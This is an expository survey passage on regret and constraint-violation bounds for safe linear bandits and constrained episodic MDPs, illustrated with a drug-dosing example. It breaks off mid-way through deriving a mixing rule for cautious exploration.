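# Regret and sample-complexity bounds for learning under safety constraints in bandits and episodic Markov decision processes

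## Bandits, episodic decision processes and the tools for bounding regret

Learning under safety constraints is a branch of the theory of sequential decision-making. It deals with a learner that picks an action over and over, sees a noisy reward and a noisy cost after each pick, and has to keep the cost under a fixed limit without knowing beforehand which actions go over it. Researchers in the area mostly want to know how much reward such a learner loses before it settles on a good permitted action, and how much of that loss comes from the limit. (A learner with no limit at all also loses reward while it finds its way.)

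A doctor must choose a dose of a new drug as patients arrive one at a time. A higher dose probably relieves the symptom better but causes worse side effects. Nobody knows the dose-response curve for either, and each patient's response is a noisy measurement of both. The doctor does know the limit on the average severity of side effects. If she stays at a low dose she knows is safe, she never learns whether a higher one would also have been safe. If she tries high doses to find out, some patients suffer worse side effects. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) uses a drug of this kind as one of its motivating cases.

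### Bandits with a reward and a cost

The simplest model is the multi-armed bandit, which has A actions, or "arms". In each of T rounds, the learner pulls one arm and receives a reward drawn from that arm's fixed, unknown distribution. For example, choosing among five possible doses is a five-armed bandit problem. Pulling one arm gives no information about the others, so the learner has to try them all.

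The stochastic linear bandit drops that independence. Each action is a vector x of d features, and its mean reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ⟩, where θ is an unknown vector shared by all actions. There can be infinitely many actions, because every trial gives information about θ and the learner has only d numbers to find. If the actions are the standard basis vectors, this is the multi-armed bandit with d = A. In contextual versions, the set of available actions changes from round to round, as it would if the features included the patient's weight.

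Safety adds a second signal. After choosing x_t, the learner sees two numbers:

reward = ⟨x_t, θ⟩ + noise, cost = ⟨x_t, μ⟩ + noise

Here μ is a second unknown vector, and the learner should choose actions whose mean cost ⟨x, μ⟩ is at most a threshold τ. The learner knows τ but not μ, so it does not know which actions are feasible. If it knew μ, it could remove the unsafe actions and run an ordinary bandit algorithm on the rest. The constraint applies only to the mean, so a single patient can still react badly to a dose that counts as safe. Hard enforcement requires the algorithm to meet the threshold in every round, while soft enforcement only requires the total excess to grow more slowly than T.

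Regret is the total reward lost against x⋆, the best action that satisfies the constraint:

R(T) = Σ_{t ≤ T} ( ⟨x⋆, θ⟩ − ⟨x_t, θ⟩ )

An unsafe action may earn more than x⋆, which makes its term in the sum negative. Gangrade and Saligrama (2025), in *Constrained Linear Thompson Sampling*, therefore count only the positive part of each term, so that a learner cannot offset poor rounds by taking unsafe actions in others. Under either definition, regret proportional to T means that the learner never gets better, while regret of order √T means that its average loss per round shrinks like 1/√T.

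Most of the theorems are high-probability bounds, which state that the regret is at most a given amount with probability at least 1 − δ. The user picks δ, and a smaller δ usually increases the bound only through a factor like log(1/δ). The notation O(·) hides constants, and Õ(·) also hides logarithmic factors. This makes rates easier to compare, but it makes the bounds misleading as forecasts of actual losses. At a million rounds, for example, √T is 1,000 and log T is about 14, so a single hidden factor of log T makes the bound about 14 times larger than √T suggests.

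### Error bars from data that the learner chose itself

To estimate θ, nearly every algorithm for linear bandits uses regularised least squares. Write y_s for the reward in round s, and let

V_t = I + Σ_{s < t} x_s x_sᵀ, θ̂_t = V_t⁻¹ Σ_{s < t} y_s x_s

The matrix V_t records how much the learner has explored each direction. The identity matrix I keeps it invertible before there are data, and many papers multiply I by a weight λ. The width w_t(x) = √(xᵀ V_t⁻¹ x) measures how uncertain the learner still is about an action x. It is small in directions with plenty of data, and it equals the length of x when x is orthogonal to every action tried so far.

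Textbook confidence intervals for regression do not apply here, because the data points depend on each other: the learner picked each action in the light of earlier rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, got around this with a martingale argument that measures the accumulated noise in units of V_t itself. Suppose that θ and all actions have length at most 1 and that the noise has tails no heavier than a standard normal variable's. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ and for all rounds at once,

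(θ̂_t − θ)ᵀ V_t (θ̂_t − θ) ≤ β_t², where β_t = 1 + √(2 log(1/δ) + log det V_t)

The confidence ellipsoid is the set of all vectors that satisfy this inequality in place of θ. It is centred at θ̂_t and is thin along the directions the learner has tested. Since log det V_t is at most d log(1 + t/d), the radius β_t grows like √d, up to logarithms. If θ lies in the ellipsoid, then by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the estimate ⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ is off by at most β_t · w_t(x) for every action x.

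The cost vector μ has an ellipsoid of the same shape, because the learner observes reward and cost at the same actions and V_t depends only on the actions. With m constraints, Gangrade and Saligrama need m + 1 ellipsoids to hold simultaneously, which only replaces log(1/δ) by log((m+1)/δ). Estimating the constraints therefore adds little to the regret bound. Safety increases regret because a careful learner is not free to collect data at every action.

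### The elliptical potential lemma

Error bars for single rounds have to turn into a bound on the total, and the tool for that is the elliptical potential lemma. For any sequence of actions of length at most 1,

w_1(x_1)² + … + w_T(x_T)² ≤ 2d log(1 + T/d)

Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues trace the proof to work by Lai, Robbins and Wei around 1980. It follows the determinant of V_t. Playing x_t multiplies this determinant by 1 + w_t(x_t)². Since z ≤ 2 log(1 + z) for z between 0 and 1, the sum of squared widths is at most twice the logarithm of the final determinant. That determinant is the product of d eigenvalues whose sum is at most d + T. Such a product is largest when the eigenvalues are all equal, so the determinant is at most (1 + T/d)^d.

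In one dimension, for example, if the learner plays x = 1 every time, then V_t = t and the squared widths are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, so their sum grows like log T. If the learner rotates through d directions, the sum contains one such series for each direction.

The regret proofs use the sum of the widths themselves, which is at most √(2dT log(1 + T/d)) by a second use of Cauchy–Schwarz. Multiplying this bound by the radius β_T, which is of order √d, gives d√T up to logarithmic factors. One factor of √d comes from the number of directions to explore and the other from the size of the ellipsoid. The factor of √T comes from error bars that shrink like one over the square root of the number of observations.

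The lemma holds for any sequence of actions, including one restricted by a safety rule, so proofs for constrained problems can use it unchanged. But it covers only the actions the learner plays. Abeille and Lazaric (2016), in *Linear Thompson Sampling Revisited*, point out that a learner that repeats one action forever predicts that action's reward very well but learns nothing about the rest of θ. An algorithm therefore needs an exploration rule that ties regret to prediction error, because low prediction error alone does not guarantee low regret.

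Later work has found little room to tighten the lemma. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret for Linearly Parameterized Bandits* (2019) gives a one-dimensional example on which the usual argument is tight, so proofs of this type cannot remove all their log T factors. This limits the method of proof but is not a lower bound on regret. *The Elliptical Potential Lemma Revisited* (2020) gives a different proof using linear algebra, and *Prior Diffusiveness and Regret in the Linear-Gaussian Bandit* (2026) extends the lemma from the identity starting matrix used above to one close to zero.

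### Upper confidence bounds

The best-understood exploration rule is optimism: judge each action by the most favourable value that the data allow. In the linear bandit the learner plays the action with the largest upper confidence bound,

⟨x, θ̂_t⟩ + β_t · w_t(x)

An action can score well because its estimated reward is high or because the learner has little data on it, and either is a reason to try it.

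Without constraints, the learner chooses the action x_t with the largest upper bound. As long as θ lies in the ellipsoid, the upper bound of x⋆ is at least its true value ⟨x⋆, θ⟩, so the upper bound of x_t is also at least ⟨x⋆, θ⟩. The regret in round t is therefore at most the gap between the upper bound of x_t and its true value, which is at most 2β_t · w_t(x_t). Summing over rounds and applying the elliptical potential lemma gives total regret Õ(d√T).

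No algorithm can do much better in general. Rusmevichientong and Tsitsiklis proved in 2010 that when the actions form the unit sphere, every algorithm has regret of order at least d√T on some instance. Finding the action with the largest upper bound is NP-hard for general action sets, but Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that the learner needs to solve this problem again only when det V_t has doubled. This happens about log T times and multiplies the main term of the regret bound by √2.

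For the multi-armed bandit the same rule uses each arm's average reward plus an interval that shrinks with the number of pulls. Let Δ_i be the gap between the best arm's mean and arm i's. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most the sum over all suboptimal arms of

3Δ_i + (16/Δ_i) · log(2A/(Δ_i δ))

This expression does not depend on T, but it is compatible with a classical theorem of Lai and Robbins that expected regret must grow at least like log T. The high-probability bound excludes the event that the intervals fail, which has probability δ. In that event the regret may be as large as T, which can add as much as δT to the expected regret. Setting δ = 1/T reduces this contribution to a constant but brings back the log T.

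The gap-dependent bound grows without limit as the gaps shrink to zero, but each pull of an arm with a small gap adds little regret. Bounding the regret from arms with gaps below √(A/T) separately gives a total of Õ(√(AT)), whatever the gaps are.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling replaces the search for the most favourable θ by a random draw. The learner samples

θ̃_t = θ̂_t + β_t · V_t^(−1/2) η_t

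with η_t a random vector such as a standard Gaussian, and then plays the action that would be best if θ̃_t were true. That is one ordinary linear optimisation per round, which is much of the method's appeal. The original Bayesian version has no factor β_t: it draws from the posterior distribution of θ.

The method's guarantee depends on whether regret is Bayesian or worst-case. Bayesian regret is averaged over θ drawn from a prior that the algorithm knows, and Russo and Van Roy proved that the plain version achieves Õ(d√T). A bound on worst-case regret, the kind that matters for safety guarantees, must hold for every θ. Abeille and Lazaric prove a worst-case bound of Õ(d^{3/2}√T), the same order as an earlier result of Agrawal and Goyal.

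The extra √d comes from the need to be optimistic often enough. The loss in round t is the sum of two differences: the true value of x⋆ minus the sampled value of x_t, and the sampled value of x_t minus its true value. The elliptical potential lemma bounds the second difference. The first is never positive under upper confidence bounds but can be positive under sampling. Abeille and Lazaric control it by requiring that η_t reach at least 1 in any given direction with some fixed probability. A fixed share of samples is then optimistic, and the actions from those rounds are informative enough to keep the regret small in the rounds between. But a random vector with that property in all d directions has length about √d, so samples can lie up to √d times as far from the ellipsoid's centre as its edge, and the regret bound grows by the same factor.

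*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) shows that the widening by β_t is necessary in general. It constructs instances on which Thompson sampling without it has linear regret for a number of rounds exponential in d. In these instances, the learner ends up choosing between an excellent action and the zero action. Its estimate of the excellent action's reward is wrong by order √d, and the random perturbation can correct only an error of order 1, so the learner picks the zero action, gains no information, and faces the same choice again. A mismatch between the real noise and the noise the algorithm assumes is enough to cause this, even when the real noise is smaller.

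Abeille, Janz and Pike-Burke (2025), in *When and why randomised exploration works (in linear bandits)*, found a class of problems where plain Thompson sampling reaches O(d√T log T). The action set has to be smooth and strongly convex, which roughly means rounded everywhere, like a Euclidean ball. On such a set, a small change in the sampled θ̃_t moves the action a little, so even samples that are not optimistic yield information. This is the first non-trivial linear setting in which Thompson sampling has the optimal dependence on d. A linear safety constraint cuts a flat face into a ball, so the feasible set no longer meets the condition.

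### Episodic decision processes

In a bandit, an action does not affect the situations the learner faces later. In a course of treatment over several weeks, each dose can change the patient's later condition, so the model becomes an episodic finite-horizon Markov decision process (MDP) with S states, A actions and H steps. The learner goes through K episodes, one per patient, and the state is the patient's condition. At step h, in state s, the learner takes an action a, collects a reward r_h(s, a) between 0 and 1, and moves to state s′ with probability P_h(s′ | s, a). A policy π gives the probability of each action at each step and state.

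The value function of a policy is the reward that it expects from a given step and state to the end of the episode. Write V_r(π) for its value from the start of the episode, and V_c(π) for the same expectation with a cost c_h(s, a) in place of the reward. A constrained MDP is then the problem

maximise V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ τ

and regret is the sum over K episodes of the gap between V_r(π⋆) and the value of the policy played, with π⋆ the best policy that meets the constraint. Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, let the learner know r and c and leave only the transition probabilities unknown. They note that their results extend easily to unknown rewards and costs.

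Without a constraint, one can solve a known MDP backwards by finding the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on. This method fails under a constraint on the total cost, because the cost incurred in one state limits how much the policy can incur in others, so π⋆ need not be the best policy from a later step onwards. π⋆ may also have to randomise. For example, if there is a single step with two actions, one with reward 1 and cost 1 and the other with reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost threshold is 1/2, the best policy chooses each action with probability 1/2.

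The way out is to describe a policy by where it goes. Its occupancy measure q_h(s, a) is the probability that the policy is in state s at step h and takes action a there. In these terms both reward and cost are plain weighted sums, and the constrained MDP becomes a linear program:

- maximise Σ q_h(s, a) r_h(s, a) over all h, s and a
- subject to Σ q_h(s, a) c_h(s, a) ≤ τ
- with all probability at step 1 on the starting state
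- with Σ_a q_{h+1}(s′, a) = Σ_{s,a} P_h(s′ | s, a) q_h(s, a) for every s′ and h < H
- and q_h(s, a) ≥ 0 throughout

The fourth line requires the flow into each state to equal the flow out of it. Dividing q_h(s, a) by its sum over actions gives the policy's probability of choosing action a in state s at step h. The program has SAH unknowns, and standard solvers can handle it if the transition probabilities are known. A learner has to use estimates of these probabilities instead.

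The other standard device is the Lagrangian, which turns the constraint into a price λ ≥ 0 on cost:

L(π, λ) = V_r(π) − λ (V_c(π) − τ)

For a fixed λ, maximising L over policies is an ordinary MDP with reward r − λc, so backward calculation works again. Because the constrained problem is a linear program, its value equals the smallest value of this maximum over all λ ≥ 0. Solving the problem therefore amounts to finding the minimising λ, which primal-dual algorithms do by raising or lowering λ as they go. However, this λ does not by itself determine the optimal policy. In the coin example the minimising λ is 1, at which both actions are worth the same, and only a mixture of the two meets the threshold exactly.

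### What learning costs without a constraint

The optimal regret for unconstrained episodic MDPs is known up to logarithmic factors. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a regret bound of order min{√(SAH³K), HK}, which matches the known lower bound for every number of episodes K.

The rate follows from the same kind of argument as in bandits, with visit counts in place of confidence ellipsoids. After N visits to one of the SAH combinations of state, action and step, the learner's error in estimating the expected value of the next state is about √(variance/N), where the variance is that of the next state's value. Over one episode these variances add up to at most H² in expectation, because their sum cannot exceed the variance of the total reward. Over all K episodes they therefore add up to at most KH². The 1/N terms add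 up to about SAH, times a logarithm. Ignoring the logarithm, Cauchy–Schwarz bounds the sum of the errors by about √(KH² · SAH) = √(SAH³K). A cruder analysis that bounds each variance separately by H² gives H⁴ under the root instead of H³.

The hard part, which this sketch omits, is that the learner estimates values and transition probabilities from the same data, so the two errors depend on each other. Handling every possible next state separately avoids the problem but adds another factor of S under the root. Liu and colleagues attribute the excess regret of some earlier constrained algorithms to this step. Earlier unconstrained algorithms reached √(SAH³K), but only after a long burn-in. UCBVI, an optimistic algorithm from 2017, needs about S³AH³ episodes before its bound becomes optimal, which is 80 billion episodes with 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps. Zhang and colleagues achieve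 the optimal bound without a burn-in.

Often the goal is a good policy at the end, and the reward along the way matters less. Sample complexity is the number of episodes that a learner needs before it can return a policy within ε of the best. A regret bound converts directly: pick one of the K policies at random at the start of an episode, and this mixture falls short of the optimum by the regret divided by K, about √(SAH³/K). Setting that equal to ε gives

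K ≈ SAH³/ε²

With the same 100 states, 10 actions and 20 steps, ε = 1 and a maximum total reward of 20, this comes to 8 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The order is optimal for every ε, and it would stay the same if the learner had a simulator that let it sample any state and action.

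## What it means to satisfy a constraint while learning

Without a constraint, a learner can try anything, and regret is the only quantity to bound. A cost limit means that violations must be bounded too, and researchers measure these in several ways that are not interchangeable. For example, an algorithm can have zero violation on one measure even though half of its actions break the limit.

A small example shows how the measures differ. The doctor can give a high dose (arm 1), with mean reward 1 and mean cost 1, or a low dose (arm 2), with mean reward 0.4 and mean cost 0. The threshold τ is 0.5. Suppose for now that she knows these numbers, so the only question is which treatment plans count as safe.

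### Safe actions and safe policies

The strictest requirement applies to each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, it demands

⟨x_t, μ⟩ ≤ τ for every round t ≤ T

This rules out the high dose, so the doctor gives everyone the low dose and earns 0.4 per patient.

It matters whether δ covers one round or the whole run. Khezeli and Bitar (2020), in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, let the learner choose a failure probability δ_t for each round separately. If δ_t stays at 0.05, the definition tolerates about 50 unsafe actions in 1,000 rounds. If the δ_t add up to at most δ, the chance of even one unsafe action in the whole run is at most δ. (Their limit is a floor under the mean reward instead of a cap on a separate cost, but the definition has the same form.)

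A weaker requirement applies to the policy π_t, the probability distribution from which the learner draws its action. With c(a) for the mean cost of action a, it reads

Σ_a π_t(a) c(a) ≤ τ for every round t ≤ T

Pacchiano and colleagues study both versions and call this one a constraint in expectation. The expectation is only over the draw of the action. The learner must still estimate c from data, so this guarantee can also fail with probability δ. In the example, the doctor can toss a fair coin for each patient. The expected cost is exactly 0.5 and the expected reward is 0.7, but half the patients receive a dose over the threshold.

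The two requirements also have different optimal solutions, so the same strategy can have different regret under each. Giving everyone the low dose has zero regret against the best safe action, but a regret of 0.3T against the best safe policy, which is the coin toss. Comparing regret bounds from the two settings therefore requires checking which benchmark each bound uses.

Work on constrained MDPs nearly always uses the policy version. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, define zero violation as V_c(π_k) ≤ τ in all K episodes, with probability at least 1 − δ. A single course of treatment can still go over the limit under such a policy, through a random choice of dose or an unlucky change in the patient's condition. (Constraints at every step of an episode are stricter.)

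### Adding up the violations

Soft enforcement needs a way to total the violations. Write c_t for the mean cost of the action or policy that the learner plays in round t. The two usual totals are

positive violation = Σ_{t ≤ T} max(c_t − τ, 0)

signed violation = Σ_{t ≤ T} (c_t − τ)

In *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020) define both signed and positive violation for episodic problems. They note that a bound on the positive violation implies the same bound on the signed violation, but the converse fails because errors can cancel in the signed violation.

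If the doctor alternates the two doses, each high dose adds 0.5 to the signed violation and each low dose takes 0.5 away, so the total is zero after every pair of patients. The positive violation is 0.5 · T/2 = T/4. It grows in proportion to T, so alternating fails soft enforcement as badly as any plan with this share of high doses can. For an even number of rounds, the plans compare as follows:

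| Plan | Every action safe | Every policy safe | Positive violation | Signed violation | Expected reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low dose for everyone | yes | yes | 0 | −T/2 | 0.4T |
| Coin toss for each patient | no | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.7T |
| Alternate the doses | no | no | T/4 | 0 | 0.7T |
| Low dose for the first half, then high | no | no | T/4 | 0 | 0.7T |

The coin toss has zero positive violation only because the table uses the policy's expected cost in each round. Using the cost of the dose actually given would produce about T/4, as for alternating. This choice also matters in published bounds. In *Model-Free, Regret-Optimal Best Policy Identification in Online CMDPs* (2023), the algorithm alternates among several policies, and its violation bound lets episodes below the cost limit offset those above it. An appendix shows that drawing one of these policies at random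 in each episode gives a bound of order H√K, up to logarithms, without this offsetting. Random drawing evens out the expected cost each patient faces before the draw, but it doesn't change how often each policy is used in the long run.

A signed total can also hide violations, whether they come before or after the safe episodes that offset them. Efroni and colleagues bound the signed violation after every episode up to K, so a learner cannot start with a long run of unsafe policies and make up for it later. This bound still allows the plan in the last row of the table, whose signed violation is never above zero. Gangrade and Saligrama describe that plan as "banking" safety and using it to offset later violations, and they exclude it by using the positive violation.

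Liu, Zhou and colleagues prove that the violation of one of their algorithms stays below a constant however large K becomes, but they take the positive part after summing over episodes. An algorithm that alternates between two policies can have zero violation by that measure and a positive violation of K/4. The constant bound therefore neither implies nor follows from a √K bound on positive violation.

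With several constraints, there are also two ways to combine the violations. Gangrade and Saligrama take the largest excess in each round and sum these over rounds, whereas Efroni and colleagues sum each constraint's excesses over rounds and take the largest total. If a learner exceeds one constraint by 0.5 in odd rounds and another by 0.5 in even rounds, the first method gives T/2 after T rounds and the second gives T/4. The two results can differ by at most a factor of m, the number of constraints.

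Unsafe rounds can also offset losses in the regret, but *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (2026) bounds this offset using the Lagrange multiplier λ. A policy can beat the best safe policy only in rounds where it exceeds the threshold, and by at most the optimal multiplier times the excess. In the example the optimal multiplier is 0.6, since raising τ by 0.01 would let the doctor give the high dose in another 1% of rounds and earn 0.006 more. The high dose exceeds the threshold by 0.5 and beats the coin toss by 0.3, which is exactly the bound of 0.6 · 0.5. When the positive violation is small, negative regret can therefore offset only small losses in other rounds.

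### When only the final policy has to be safe

The weakest requirement places no limit on costs during learning. The learner experiments for some number of rounds and then returns a policy. Only that policy has to meet the threshold, either exactly (strict feasibility) or within ε (relaxed feasibility). This suits learning in a simulator. The doctor could give each dose 1,000 times, incurring a positive violation of 500, and then recommend whatever the data support.

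Some work still tracks violations during learning. *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Linear Constraints* (2024) studies how to find the best policy with as few samples as possible, and gives an upper bound of order t√d on positive violation after t rounds. Because this bound grows linearly with t, it offers almost no protection during learning, though none is required.

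Signed violation is enough for this purpose. If the learner returns a policy that picks one of its T past policies at random, the expected cost is τ plus 1/T times the signed violation. For example, a learner that alternated the doses would return the coin toss, which is safe as a policy.

### Knapsack and conservative bandits

Knapsack bandits also combine rewards with a limit, but the limit applies to a running total. Each pull uses up a random amount of a single budget, and the run stops when the budget is gone. With a budget of T/2, the doctor could give the low dose to the first half of the patients and the high dose to the second half, and finish just as the budget runs out. This plan is sensible if cost means money or stock, but if cost means side effects, giving the first half the low dose does not protect the second half. Efroni and colleagues also note that in their problem the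 length of the run does not depend on the violations.

A conservative bandit has a floor under its cumulative reward, set relative to a baseline whose mean reward is at least b₀. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner must satisfy

Σ_{s ≤ t} ⟨x_s, θ⟩ ≥ (1 − α) · t · b₀ for every t

where α is the fraction of the baseline's reward that the learner may give up. Let b₀ = 0.4 and α = 0.1. After nine rounds of the baseline the learner has earned 3.6, which is also the floor for ten rounds, so it can spend the tenth round on a dose with no benefit whatever. A stage-wise floor of 0.36 would forbid that dose in every round. Khezeli and Bitar show that the stage-wise floor is the stronger condition: a learner that stays above (1 − α)b₀ in each round, with failure probabilities that add up to at most δ, also satisfies the conservative constraint.

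Pacchiano and colleagues point out that in both problems the permitted actions depend on what the learner did before. By contrast, under a stage-wise constraint with a fixed threshold, an unsafe dose stays unsafe no matter how cautious the learner was in previous rounds.

### Three margins

Bounds for constrained learning often contain the inverse of some distance to the threshold, and papers use three different distances:

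- The baseline margin g is τ minus the known cost of the baseline, or τ minus a known upper bound on that cost.
- The Slater margin ρ is the largest distance below τ that any policy attains. Slater's condition, a standard assumption in convex optimisation, here means that ρ is positive.
- The slack of the optimum is τ minus the cost of the best safe action or policy.

The learner knows g but usually not the other two. Suppose the clinic currently gives the high dose to a random 49% of patients, and the doctor knows that the expected cost of this policy is 0.49. Then g = 0.01. The low dose has cost 0, so ρ = 0.5. The best policy is the coin toss, which has cost 0.5 and therefore zero slack. A factor of 1/g is then 100, while a factor of 1/ρ is only 2. A bound that required positive slack at the optimum would not apply.

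Even a low-risk baseline can have a small g. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, define g through upper bounds on the baseline's costs and note that loose bounds make it small. If the baseline is the low dose but the doctor knows only that its cost is at most 0.45, then g = 0.05, although the true distance is 0.5.

The optimum can have zero slack however large ρ is. Zuo and Stradi mention that Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis proved sharper regret bounds in 2019 for problems where the optimal action has a known positive slack. That is a strong assumption, because when the learner can mix policies freely, the best policy has no slack whenever the constraint lowers the achievable reward. If it had slack, moving a little towards a better unsafe policy would raise the reward and still respect the threshold.

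With several constraints, a policy's margin is its smallest distance to any threshold. Mixing actions can then give a larger margin than any single action has. For example, if one action is 0.5 below the first threshold and 0.01 below the second, and another is 0.01 below the first and 0.5 below the second, each has a margin of 0.01, but an even mixture of the two has a margin of 0.255. In episodic problems, costs add up over H steps, so dividing a margin by H makes it comparable with a bandit margin. A margin of 1 over a 20-step episode is 0.05 per step.

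### Why hard enforcement needs a baseline

Now suppose the doctor knows only that one dose has mean cost 1 and the other 0.2, but not which is which. If she gives dose A with probability p and dose B otherwise, her expected cost is p + 0.2(1 − p) in one case and 0.2p + (1 − p) in the other. These add up to 1.2, so at least one is 0.6 or more, which is over the threshold of 0.5. She has no data before the first patient, so no algorithm can guarantee a safe first round in both cases. Pacchiano and colleagues therefore call a known safe action "absolutely necessary" for a constraint that must hold from the first round.

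The learner needs a baseline action or policy that is safe in every case it cannot yet rule out, but the baseline need not come from past practice. Khezeli and Bitar derive one from the assumption, standard in linear bandits, that the unknown vector has bounded length. For costs, if μ has length at most 1, an action of length 0.3 has cost at most 0.3, so with τ = 0.5 it is a baseline with g = 0.2.

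It also needs a strict margin if it is to learn anything. Let the baseline have a known cost c₀ and let every cost be at most 1. The learner can safely give an untested dose with probability p if (1 − p)c₀ + p ≤ τ, that is, if

p ≤ g / (1 − c₀)

For c₀ = 0.45 and τ = 0.5, this allows the new dose for about one patient in eleven. For c₀ = 0.5, it allows none, and the learner must keep using its baseline unless it has other information about the new dose.

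When every action has to be safe and the arms are unrelated, even a baseline with a large margin is not enough. Pacchiano and colleagues show that the problem is then unsolvable for plain multi-armed bandits, because pulling the safe arm reveals nothing about the others. In the two-dose example, a doctor who starts with the low dose must stay there forever. She loses nothing by this if the high dose has a cost of 1, but loses 0.6 per patient if its cost is 0.3, and she can't find out which is true because her data look the same in both cases. Linear bandits avoid this problem when the action set contains the whole line from the baseline to every other action. By the same calculation as above, the learner can then safely take an action a small fraction p of the way towards an untested one and learn about the costs in that direction.

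Soft enforcement needs no baseline because the learner can find out which actions are unsafe by trying them. Suppose the noise is standard normal and the learner drops an arm once it is confident, with error probability about 1/T, that the arm's cost exceeds τ. An arm whose cost exceeds τ by ε then takes roughly 2 log T/ε² pulls to rule out. For the high dose, with ε = 0.5 and a million rounds, this is about 110 pulls and a positive violation of 55. A smaller excess takes longer to detect but adds less violation per pull. The arm's total violation is about 2 log T/ε, and never more than εT. For any ε, the smaller of these two amounts is at most √(2T log T), so the violation per round shrinks to zero as T grows.

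The learner still needs some safe action to exist, or it would have nothing to settle on. Efroni and colleagues assume only that a feasible policy exists, not that the learner knows it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues also consider an intermediate case, where the learner knows the cost of some strictly safe policy but not the policy itself. The learner then knows how much slack the constraint allows but not what to do in the first episode, and for this case they aim for bounded signed violation instead of zero violation.

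## Linear bandits with no violations: pessimism about cost, optimism about reward

Under hard enforcement, a learner may play only actions that its data already show to be safe. The best safe action often has a cost exactly at the threshold, so any uncertainty in its estimated cost rules it out. Algorithms for safe linear bandits differ mainly in how they work towards this action before they are allowed to play it.

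### Safe-LUCB

*Linear Stochastic Bandits Under Safety Constraints* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2019) is motivated by systems such as a power grid, whose operator must manage demand cheaply without ever exceeding the grid's operating limits. In the model, a single unknown vector θ determines both reward and cost. An action x has mean reward ⟨x, θ⟩ and cost ⟨Bx, θ⟩, where the learner knows the matrix B. The learner never observes the cost, so it must infer the cost from what the rewards reveal about θ.

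The Safe-LUCB algorithm spends its first T′ rounds exploring with random actions that are known to be safe. The learner knows an upper bound S on the length of θ, so by Cauchy–Schwarz every action x for which Bx has length at most τ/S is safe, whatever θ is. These actions form a small region around the origin, and the learner samples from it. The random actions cover all directions, so the smallest eigenvalue of V_t grows in proportion to T′, and the error bars in every direction shrink like 1/√T′.

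After that, the learner keeps an inner estimate of the safe set: the actions that meet the constraint for every vector in the confidence ellipsoid. From this set it plays the action with the largest upper confidence bound. Write U_t(x) for that bound. The regret in round t is then

( ⟨x⋆, θ⟩ − U_t(x_t) ) + ( U_t(x_t) − ⟨x_t, θ⟩ )

The second bracket is a prediction error, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds its sum by Õ(d√T) as usual. Without a constraint, the first bracket is never positive, because x⋆ is one of the actions the learner compares. But if x⋆ lies outside the inner estimate, the first bracket can be positive in every round. Amani and colleagues call this extra loss the "regret of safety".

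Its size depends on the slack of x⋆. Suppose the slack is σ > 0 and the learner knows σ. Then x⋆ enters the inner estimate once twice the error bar on its cost is below σ. For a fixed dimension, this requires T′ of order log T/σ². From then on the algorithm behaves like an unconstrained one, and the total regret is Õ(√T).

With zero slack, no finite amount of exploration guarantees that x⋆ enters the estimated safe set. The learner can still play a scaled-down copy αx⋆, whose cost is α times as large. If the error bar on the cost of x⋆ is e, then α = τ/(τ + 2e) is small enough, and scaling down loses at most about 2e/τ in reward per round. After T′ rounds of exploration, e is of order 1/√T′, so the later rounds lose about T/√T′ in total, while exploration loses about T′. Setting T′ = T^{2/3} balances the two losses and gives a regret of Õ(T^{2/3}). For a million rounds this is 10,000, compared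 with 1,000 for √T, ignoring constants.

A learner that does not know the slack has to plan as if it were zero and accept the T^{2/3} bound, even if the true slack is large. Amani and colleagues propose a variant, GSLUCB, that computes a lower confidence bound on the slack as it explores and stops exploring once it has explored enough for a slack of that size. In a simulation with positive slack, it did better than planning for zero slack, but it has no regret bound, and the lower confidence bound is hard to compute in general.

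The analysis's weak point is that it bounds e using only data from the random phase. Later data also shrink the error bars, but only in the directions the learner chooses, and the proof does not control which directions those are. The paper leaves open whether any algorithm can beat T^{2/3} when the slack is zero.

### How a cautious learner gets stuck

*Stochastic Bandits with Linear Constraints* (Pacchiano, Bartlett and colleagues, 2020) shows how to avoid random exploration when the learner observes costs as well as rewards. It applies the method to constraints on policies. The extended version by Pacchiano and colleagues also covers constraints on single actions, where the idea is easier to see.

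The learner has a baseline x₀ with known reward r₀ and known cost c₀, so the baseline margin is g = τ − c₀. An algorithm can fail badly if it simply plays the action with the largest upper bound on reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most τ.

In this example, the cost threshold is 0.5, and the baseline has reward 0.5 and cost 0.45. The learner also has a safe action b, which it has played often enough to know that its reward is 0.6. A third action, the candidate, has reward 0.7 and cost 0.5, which makes it the best safe action. The learner's estimates of the candidate's reward and cost are correct, but both have error bars of 0.3. The candidate's cost could therefore be as high as 0.8, so the learner can't play it. It can play an action one seventh of the way from the baseline to the candidate. The upper bound on that action's reward is 6/7 · 0.5 + 1/7 · 1.0, or about 0.57.

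Since b offers 0.6, the learner plays b. If b's features are orthogonal to the candidate's, this gives no information about the candidate, and the learner faces the same choice in the next round. It loses 0.1 per round forever. (The error bars do widen slowly as t grows, but this doesn't help, because a wider error bar on cost also shortens the step that the learner may take.)

### The mixing rule

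The figure of one seventh comes from the same calculation that limits how often a learner may try an untested dose, with the candidate's pessimistic cost C in place of the worst possible cost of 1. If x is the candidate, the largest weight γ for which the action (1 − γ)x₀ + γx is certain to be safe is

γ = (τ − c₀) / (C − c₀)

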